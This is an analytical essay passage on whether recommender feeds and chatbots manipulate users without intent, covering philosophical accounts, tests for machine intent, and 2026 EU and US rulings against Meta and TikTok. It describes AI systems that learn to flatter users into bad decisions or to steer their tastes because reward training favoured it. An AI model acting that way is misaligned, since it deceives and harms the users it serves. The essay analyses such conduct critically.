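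These accounts separate manipulation from accident, and they match how people usually blame each other. But they can treat identical influences differently. Suppose two companies send their users the same notification, which makes people feel guilty for neglecting their friends. The first company chose the wording to make people feel guilty, while the second kept it because it won an A/B test. If manipulation requires intending to exploit people's guilt, only the first company manipulates its users.

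A defender of the intent requirement can reply that a murder and an accidental death can look the same. But the second company's notification isn't much like an accident, since the company will send it again tomorrow because it works.

### An aim combined with recklessness

Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do what he wants, together with recklessness about how he does it. He needn't think of it as manipulation, or even be aware that he has the aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne still considers the presents manipulative, and suggests that Joan may have an unconscious motive.

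On Baron's account, the second company can manipulate its users without wanting them to feel guilty. It wants them to open the app, and it keeps whatever wording brings them back without asking why it works. On this account, the same conduct can also become manipulative as a company learns more. Facebook's 2018 ranking change may have been an honest mistake, but keeping most of the formula after its researchers' warnings looks much more like recklessness.

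It is less clear who in a company has to be reckless. An engineer may know that a notification brings people back, a researcher may know that it upsets them, and the manager who approves it may have seen only a chart. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022), Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that when systems maximise engagement, manipulation emerges from the whole arrangement, much like collective action, and that nobody can trace it to one person's intentions.

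Allen Wood thinks that advertising as an institution, and even the free market, can manipulate people without any person or group doing so. Baron answers that it would be better to say the advertisers do the manipulating. Her answer works for ten soap companies that each try to make people ashamed of sweating, because each chose that message, but it works less well if the message was selected by a test and nobody noticed what it did to people.

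### Accounts that don't require an intention to manipulate

By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and does not care whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have for it. For example, a car salesman who believes that a car would suit his customer still manipulates her into buying it if he appeals to her pride because that sells cars, without caring whether the appeal helps her see why the car would suit her.

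Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, recommends an indifference criterion for chatbots and similar systems. He imagines a health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells the user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Designers who think manipulation is hidden influence could respond by labelling the message and explaining how the system chose it. Designers who think it is indifference to reasons would also have to ask whether the system would have sent the same message about a healthy meal if shame had worked just as well.

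On Klenk's account, the company with the winning notification is manipulative, because it wanted people to return and chose the wording by return visits alone. The account also covers much else, such as a shop that tests which music makes customers linger. Klenk can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. He points out that parents often influence small children without giving them reasons, which the children couldn't yet grasp. But if manipulation is this common and innocent, calling an app manipulative is a weak criticism.

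The account is also harder to apply to software than to companies, because it still requires an aim to influence someone, and disregarding a person's reasons normally implies being able to consider them. In another chapter of the same book, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson make a similar point about Baron's account. A rock shows no concern for people either, but nobody would call it insufficiently concerned.

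In his own chapter, Klenk starts from the victim's side, arguing that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello kills his wife because Iago has deceived him, and Klenk thinks that whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would be just as wrong if Iago had been a machine. This account avoids the question of intent, but it requires first judging that the machine's influence was unjust, which may be what the two sides in a dispute over a feed disagree about.

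Christian Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) also focuses on effect. He proposes that a chatbot's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those with better information and time to think. By this standard, if the woman would have kept her job had she known she would need to sell 400 loaves a day, the chatbot's praise was manipulative regardless of why the chatbot gave it.

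The test suits a decision like hers, which she can recognise as a mistake, but it is much harder to apply to a change of taste. Someone who has come to love gossip clips might endorse her feed after any amount of reflection, although she would have rejected it a year ago. The test also seems to cover honest mistakes, such as a wrong figure for the rent. Tarsney can accept that more easily than most, because he thinks AI should meet stricter standards than people do.

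### Mud on the pavement

If manipulation requires no intention, every accidental influence may seem to qualify. Pepp and colleagues illustrate this objection with Jane, who has avoided cracks in the pavement since she learned a rhyme about them as a child. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, feels a moment of needless fear and changes her step. In their other example, Daniel, who has recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking, sees a stranger in a shop who looks like his former partner and wants to buy alcohol.

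Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, typically against her interest. The mud and the stranger both seem to fit this definition, yet hardly anyone would say they manipulated Jane and Daniel.

Pepp and colleagues reply by adding a condition that a behaviour or feature that influences someone is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud doesn't meet this condition, because it would look the same if nobody minded cracks. Joan's presents do, because she gives them partly because they tend to make relatives feel guilty.

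This condition doesn't require a mind. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees, and males pollinate them while trying to mate. The flowers look this way because the resemblance attracted bees in earlier generations. Training and A/B tests can have a similar result in software. They keep behaviour that scores well, so its effect on people helps explain why it remains. Pepp and colleagues apply the condition to Facebook's advertising software, which shows a user an advertisement because of how likely she is to click on it.

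The condition also deals with a case that troubles Carroll and colleagues, in which a system does something covert and harmful while trying out actions. The behaviour would raise its reward but seems accidental, and they think a definition without intent would wrongly count it as manipulation. Under Pepp and colleagues' condition, a purely random trial wouldn't count, because its effect on people doesn't explain why it happened. If training then makes the behaviour more common because it earned a high reward, later instances can be manipulation, although nobody has formed an intention in the meantime.

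The reply from function is therefore a good one, but it is sometimes hard to tell which effect explains a feature's survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that autoplay raises watch time by 4%, with one percentage point coming from cooks who find it useful and three from people who had meant to stop. If the company keeps only changes that add at least 2%, the cooks' extra viewing would not have been enough, so the other viewers' weakness helps explain why autoplay survived. If the company keeps any change that adds at least 0.5%, autoplay would have survived without those viewers.

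Drift is harder to classify. If a myopic feed happens to show the woman two clips from genre B, and she comes to like B, the feed will go on showing it. The clips' effect on her taste then explains why she sees so much B, so the condition seems to hold. But the feed would have shown her just as much B if a friend had got her interested in it, whereas a system that has learned to steer shows her B because doing so changes her taste. There are good grounds for counting steering, but not drift, as manipulation, but Pepp and colleagues' wording doesn't clearly separate the two.

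Their condition is also necessary but not sufficient for manipulation. A good maths lesson keeps being taught because it changes what pupils believe, but it isn't manipulation. A full definition would have to specify which kinds of influence are bad, perhaps as Barnhill does.

Pepp and colleagues leave open whether manipulation, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires intent. If it does, people who call software manipulative may be speaking loosely, as they do when they say a washing machine has decided to play pranks. They still think a concept that doesn't require intent would be more useful, because regulators can examine what a system does, and why it keeps doing it, more reliably than they can judge people's hidden motives. This is a reason to change how the word is used, but it doesn't show that a flattering chatbot manipulates anyone in the ordinary sense.

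### Whether the software itself can intend

Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent could look for that intent in the trained system. Researchers have proposed tests for intent that don't depend on whether the system is conscious.

Carroll and colleagues outline a test for intent by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model of the world and its own utility function, which measures how good each outcome is for it. The long-horizon recommender in the two-genre example passes because it shows B, could have shown A, and over ten clips B earns 8.0 expected views to A's 6.0. But in this rough form, the test establishes only that the system intends to show B, not that it intends to change the user's taste.

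Under Henry Ashton's test, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Here, the result to test is the change in the woman's taste.

The recommender could instead have shown A every time. It can't observe her taste directly, but it can record that she used to watch half of the B clips and now watches nine in ten, which is a fair sign that her taste has changed.

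Whether the system foresees the change depends on how its designers built it. A simple learner may store only the total reward that tends to follow each choice. It has learned that B leads to more reward, but it has no representation of why. A system with a model of its users might predict that after four B clips, she will watch the next one with probability 0.9. That system does foresee the change, or at least its effect on her viewing.

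Both systems gain two expected views, so they could show her the same ten clips, but only the system with a model of its users would clearly pass Ashton's test.

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines an intended result as one that was a reason for the system's choice. A result counts as a reason if, had something else guaranteed it, the system would have had another option at least as good as the one it chose.

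If the woman's taste for B were going to grow on the same schedule whatever the app showed her, the app could show two A clips and then switch to B. It would get 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 6 × 0.9 = 8.1 expected views, compared with 8.0 from always showing B. In the original example, the app shows a first clip she is less likely to watch because that clip changes her taste, so it intends the change.

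The test excludes side effects. If the B clips also make her late for work, guaranteeing that she will be late wouldn't make any other sequence as good as ten B clips. The test also excludes drift caused by a myopic feed, which optimizes only for the next view. It would choose the same next clip even if the change that clip causes were guaranteed whichever clip it chose.

Unlike Ashton's test, this one doesn't depend on what the system foresees, so it can apply to a simple trial-and-error learner. For the same reason, a sceptic could say that it detects function rather than intention. An orchid would pass a similar test, because a plainer flower would do just as well if bees were certain to visit anyway.

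Real systems are also harder to test than the two-genre recommender. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models, and many systems trained by reinforcement learning, have no explicit model of the world that researchers can read. A system may also represent the world in categories that people don't use, so a researcher might find a plan to influence someone and not recognize it.

### The cost of including or leaving out intent

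Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation can differ, without settling on one definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people would raise its reward, and intent if it plans around that influence. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is whether the influence is bad for them. A feed that learned to steer people towards opera they came to love would have an incentive but might do no harm. A myopic feed could harm people if their preferences drifted as they used it, even if it had no incentive to change them.

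They think covertness is probably necessary. They call influence persuasion when the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion when the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. Wilson's relapse was neither persuasion nor coercion, since she knew what Adams was doing and didn't agree to it, but she could have refused the drink. Many people are in a similar position with autoplay. They know why the next clip has started, disapprove of it, and watch anyway.

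Harm is also hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal, that an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this to a feed requires deciding what she would have watched instead. But a definition of manipulation that ignores harm and counts all intentional influence is too broad. It would include a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, because the program is meant to change what the pupil believes.

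Researchers have not agreed how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation would require, so engineers would struggle to reduce manipulation under a definition that includes intent. A company could also use such a definition to answer any complaint by saying that its software has no intent.

Carroll and colleagues worry mainly that a definition of manipulation without intent would include accidents. Pepp and colleagues' condition depends on why the behaviour occurs, so it excludes many accidents and makes such a definition much easier to defend. Investigators would still need evidence about how a company trained and tested its system, but they could look for it in records of experiments and wouldn't have to establish what anyone intended.

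### Five cases

The table applies these accounts to five cases, assuming that no designer set out to exploit users' weaknesses.

| Case | Susser and colleagues, Noggle | Baron | Klenk | Pepp and colleagues | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay, kept after a test | No | Yes, if the company ignored where the extra minutes came from | Yes | Yes, if unwanted minutes helped it survive | Yes, for clips that viewers would have declined on reflection |
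| Ranking that the company knows is harmful | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the harmful influence is what raises engagement | Yes, where users would reject the resulting choices |
| Drift | No | Only if the company ignores a known risk | Perhaps for the clicks, but not for the change of taste | Doubtful | Unclear, because the user's standards may have changed too |
| Learned steering | Only if the system can intend | Only if the system has aims, or the company ignores a known risk | Only if the system has aims | Yes, if the influence is of a bad kind | Unclear, for the same reason as drift |
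| Flattering chatbot | Only if the system can intend | Perhaps, once the company released it despite testers' doubts | Yes, if seeking approval counts as an aim | Yes | Yes, if the praise leads to a choice the user would reject on reflection |

A "yes" in the table doesn't mean that anyone has acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A common view of such cases is that manipulation always counts against an act, but saving lives can outweigh it. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it eases awkward social situations.

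Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. If she is correct, it matters less which account of manipulation one accepts. A company wrongs vulnerable people by releasing a chatbot that encourages them to take drugs, whether or not the encouragement is manipulation. An influence can also be harmful without being manipulative. Someone whose feed has gradually changed until she regrets what she enjoys is worse off even if nothing manipulated her.

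Some definitions mix the question of whether a system is manipulative with the question of whether its designer is to blame. The encyclopedia mentions one possible definition, under which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. Suppose two companies release chatbots that flatter people into bad decisions in the same way. One company tested thoroughly for flattery but missed this form of it, while the other did not test at all. Under that definition, only the second chatbot is manipulative, although both affect users in the same way. It seems clearer to give both chatbots the same description and blame the second company more.

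Blame can also fall on different people at different times. The engineer who added autoplay for cooks had a good reason. A manager who later learned that most of the extra minutes came from people who had meant to stop, but still left autoplay on by default, would be much more to blame.

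## How the law treats intended and unintended influence

When a company keeps a feature that harms its users, its liability depends on which rule a court or regulator applies. Some rules require proof that the company knew about the harm, others require only that it should have foreseen the harm, and a few apply regardless of what the company knew or intended. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is hard to classify because its wording includes both purpose and effect.

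### Purpose and effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits marketing, supplying or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

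Suppose the woman whose bakery plan a chatbot praised borrows €60,000 to carry it out and loses the money. The praise was not subliminal, since she could read every word, but it left out facts that would have changed her mind. Losing €60,000 is significant harm for most people. Unless the omission counts as deceptive, the case depends on whether flattery that nobody at the company wanted can be "purposefully manipulative".

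If "purposefully" means that a person chose the technique in order to manipulate, the ban doesn't cover her case. The later words "or the effect" would still have a use. A company might purposefully send notifications that make people feel guilty, hoping only for more visits, and some of those people might make harmful decisions as a result. On this reading, the company breaks the law because it chose the technique, even though the distorted decisions were only an effect, but the maker of the flattering chatbot doesn't.

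The drafting history favours a broader reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. Legislators replaced those words with "the objective, or the effect", so they evidently didn't want to require an intent to distort. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the company need not intend significant harm either. But the recital also rules out presuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control, which suggests that intention still matters.

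The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 cover techniques that a system learned by itself. They treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if people designed it to undermine others' autonomy or if it objectively aims to do so. A system can therefore fall under the ban even if neither its provider nor the organisation using it meant to manipulate anyone. It may have learned to manipulate from training data full of manipulation, or because manipulation earned higher scores in training on human feedback. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned in the second way.

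The guidelines treat purpose as a property of the technique rather than of anyone's mind, much as some philosophers define manipulation by its function. On this reading, the ban would probably cover the flattering chatbot, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. A company could argue that "purposefully" requires a person with a purpose, and that legislators could have left the word out. Legislators did leave it out of Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A companion app that makes teenagers feel guilty for saying goodbye might be easier to challenge under that rule, although a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

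That threshold will probably exclude most of the ways feeds influence people. Recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time, but a gradual shift from watching cooking clips to watching gossip rarely leads to a decision that causes anyone significant harm. The ban also applies to changes in people's decisions, not their tastes. If a feed has changed what a woman likes, it is unclear what she would "otherwise" have decided, because the answer depends on whether we judge by her old tastes or her new ones.

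### Foreseeable risk under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, regulators can act against a design without showing that anyone meant to influence users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks that arise from their design, including their recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include foreseeable harm to minors and to people's mental and physical well-being. A company has this duty even if it added a feature such as autoplay for a good reason. Its state of mind does matter for fines, because the Commission can fine a company, by up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

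In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm people and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them.

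In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*, which still described it as preliminary in November. After such a finding, the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it, accept binding promises to change, or drop the case.

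In American lawsuits, Meta and other companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, The Korea Times, 2026). Even if true, this doesn't answer the European charge, because a company that never intended to addict anyone can still have failed to look for the risk.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. Article 10(1) would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The blog post *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act contains similar wording but applies it only to online platforms and exempts practices that consumer and data-protection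 law already covers. The new ban would apply to every business with an online interface. A regulator would have to show that an interface was likely to have one of the banned effects, but would not have to prove that its designers intended it.

The proposal also keeps a general test of unfairness, described in The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. If it mainly affects a vulnerable group, regulators consider its effect on an average member of that group instead, provided the business could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability. This could matter for a chatbot that is honest with most people but encourages a gullible 2% to harm themselves. Its effect on the average user would look harmless, so a regulator would have to show that its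 maker could reasonably have foreseen that group's vulnerability.

The proposal's specific rules on addictive design would be easier to enforce, because breaking one would count as unfair in itself. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* points out that a regulator would not have to show that the practice was likely to distort anyone's decision. If the law required a switch for infinite scroll, for example, the regulator would only have to show that an app didn't have one.

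Other parts of the proposal depend on what a business knows. A business could not use profiling to target advertisements at a consumer it knew "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, but it would not have to collect extra data to find out. According to the blog, this makes the ban narrower than the headlines suggest. It may also give businesses a reason to avoid finding out whether consumers are minors.

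The main political dispute is over whether users should have to turn addictive features off or agree to them first. The Commission wants people to be able to turn off features such as endless scrolling, which its consumer commissioner, Michael McGrath, says would give "more choice and control for consumers". The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes several members of the European Parliament who want the Commission to go further. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, says that hiding a switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users, even though the features are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, calls the opt-out a "historic mistake". A separate proposal, the Kids Act, already includes safer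 defaults for children.

Experiments give both sides some support. The limit-setting tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced phone use, so a switch can help people who want to cut down. But most participants in the X feed experiment were already using the default feed when it began. Some surely preferred it, but many had probably never thought about it, and a switch in the settings would do little for them. Keeping the features off by default would do more, but companies would then have a strong incentive to test consent screens and keep the one that got the most people to agree.

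The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text, and the rules would apply twelve months after it enters into force.

### Negligence and conscious disregard in Los Angeles

The Californian case against Meta and YouTube depended on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which doesn't require intent to harm. In March 2026, the jury awarded the young woman $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million (70%) and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

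The punitive half of the damages required more than carelessness, because California law allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes intending to injure someone, but also despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jury could therefore punish the companies without finding that they meant to hurt anyone. This resembles the philosophical view that a manipulator can be reckless about his methods, except that the law requires him to know about the danger.

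California law also limits whose state of mind can expose a company to punitive damages. An officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or approved the misconduct. A researcher's or engineer's knowledge is therefore not enough unless it reached someone senior who let the practice continue. This makes internal research important evidence. Meta's research included teenagers' complaints that they couldn't stop using Instagram.

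The companies asked for a new trial, partly citing Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she held that Section 230 does not cover a company's own design choices, and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. She also found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what the plaintiff saw there. Meta said it expected to win on appeal, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would also appeal.

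### Side effects as pollution in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under two kinds of law with different standards of fault. The first was the state's Unfair Practices Act, which covers knowingly misleading statements to consumers. A jury considered what Meta had told young people about the risks of its platforms and estimated how many people under 18 would not have used them if properly informed. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

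Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided, without a jury, whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that the state has two versions of this claim. Under the statute, the defendant must have created or maintained the nuisance knowingly and without lawful authority. The common law, the rules judges have developed through earlier cases, requires neither. Biedscheid found Meta liable under both versions.

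Meta's lawyers had compared its platforms to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution. The comparison suits unintended influence well because factory owners don't intend to pollute, and nuisance law has never required that intent.

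He also had considerable evidence of what Meta knew. Witnesses described an internal report showing that by 2018 the company knew autoplay, endless scroll and unimportant notifications were "addictive-like". A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent, and described how immature judgement makes teenagers vulnerable. Another, from August 2022, reported that 7.4% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week did so at hours when it was probably replacing sleep.

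Biedscheid concluded that the platforms were a nuisance because their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He found that greater anxiety, depression and sleep loss were a highly probable result of the way Meta pursued engagement, but his conclusion does not require that Meta wanted to cause these harms.

Meta was responsible for what it had told its software to maximise, even if nobody chose the individual recommendations. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that developers set the goals of ranking algorithms. He said Meta could have asked users more often what they valued, or measured value over a longer period than in its usual short experiments. Biedscheid relied on this testimony in finding that Meta could have designed its algorithms differently.

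In August 2026, he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* lists other measures that will last five years, including monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications and safeguards for chatbots. Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

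In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained Facebook users' data (Business Today, *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case*, 2026). Meta plans to appeal that order too.

### A trial that ended in a settlement

A larger group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states told the jury Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children and put profit before safety, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. The states alleged that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children, a stronger claim than negligence.

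The jury never decided the question. On 26 August, state attorneys general announced that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The sum was about a twelfth of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Under the proposed terms, Meta would also cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit the display of "like" counts. A settlement can show that a company wanted to avoid the risk of a verdict, but not that it intended to addict anyone.

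Meta also settled with two teenagers whose claims were due to be heard in the second Los Angeles trial. The Korea Times reports that by the end of October, Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was the only defendant left in that case.

### What critics of the verdicts get right

Critics doubt that anyone can say how much harm the apps caused. In Los Angeles, Meta argued that the plaintiff's difficulties had other causes, including her home life. In New Mexico, its experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred experts who had considered the evidence as a whole. One of those experts, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 in the state had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media.

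Ward's estimate deserves some caution. He based it on a 2023 survey of young people and a review of other research, and adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded. But unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, and a survey at a single point in time can't easily separate this from harm caused by social media. His figures also cover social media in general, and only half of American teenagers used Instagram daily in 2024, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied partly on school staff who said that Instagram caused them the most trouble. The internal documents are much better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much damage it did.

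Another objection is that design can't be separated from content. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has long argued that lawsuits about a platform's design are often really about the material it publishes. Infinite scroll wouldn't keep users awake if the content didn't interest them, so when it does harm, the videos must be part of the reason. If so, the Los Angeles jury would have found it nearly impossible to follow the instruction to ignore content.

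Biedscheid's orders give this objection some force. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the state's claim concerned the platform's features and not other people's posts. But according to KANW, he then repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that he saw changes to recommendations as affecting the content on the platform. Meta therefore has to pay for harm from features that the court would not make it change. This result could be defended on the grounds that a court can make a company pay for harm without telling it how to run its business. Still, an appeal court may find it hard to treat the same features as conduct when deciding liability and as speech when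 deciding the remedy.

### Whether a ranking is speech

Platforms argue that ranking posts is a form of expression. They compare it to a newspaper's choice of what goes on its front page, which the Constitution protects. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The US Supreme Court largely accepted the platforms' argument for feeds in which a platform applies its own standards about content. In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

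Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about such cases. She asked what would follow if an algorithm showed each user whatever it predicted that user would like. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts those are.

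It is hard to say whether ranking posts by a weighted formula is expressive. X's engineers decided that a predicted reply should count for more than a predicted like, which could express a view about the value of conversation, but nobody at X chose to show a particular woman an infuriating post about crime at midnight. The First Amendment may protect the whole feed if choosing the weights is expressive, but much of the feed may be unprotected if only choosing between particular posts is. In 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of a California law on addictive feeds for minors, partly because it thought that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works.

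The speech defence can also weaken a company's other defences. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a different appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok had recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge". It reasoned that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, Section 230 did not protect them, because that law covers only other people's content. Calling a ranking an editorial choice also makes it harder for a company to argue that the results were unintended. The company could still say that it meant no harm, but it would have to accept that it chose the ranking.

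### The state of mind each rule requires

None of these rules makes the trained system itself responsible. The Digital Fairness Act rows describe the Commission's proposal.

| Rule | State of mind required | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A purposefully manipulative technique, which the Commission says can be one the system learned by itself; no purpose for subliminal techniques; the distortion may be an aim or only an effect | The provider of the system and any organisation that uses it |
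| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | None, if exploiting a vulnerability has the required effect | The provider of the system and any organisation that uses it |
| Digital Services Act, duties on risk | None for a breach, but intention or negligence for a fine | The very large platform |
| Digital Fairness Act, manipulative interfaces | None, if the interface is likely to manipulate | The business that designs or runs the interface |
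| Digital Fairness Act, addictive design | None, because a breach is unfair in itself | The business that offers the service |
| California negligence | Lack of reasonable care | The company |
| California punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud, including conscious disregard of safety | The company, if someone senior committed, authorised or approved the conduct |
| New Mexico Unfair Practices Act | Knowledge that a statement is misleading | The company that made the statement |
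| New Mexico public nuisance, statute | Knowledge | Whoever creates or maintains the nuisance |
| New Mexico public nuisance, common law | No knowledge required, but the interference must be unreasonable | Whoever causes or substantially contributes to the nuisance |
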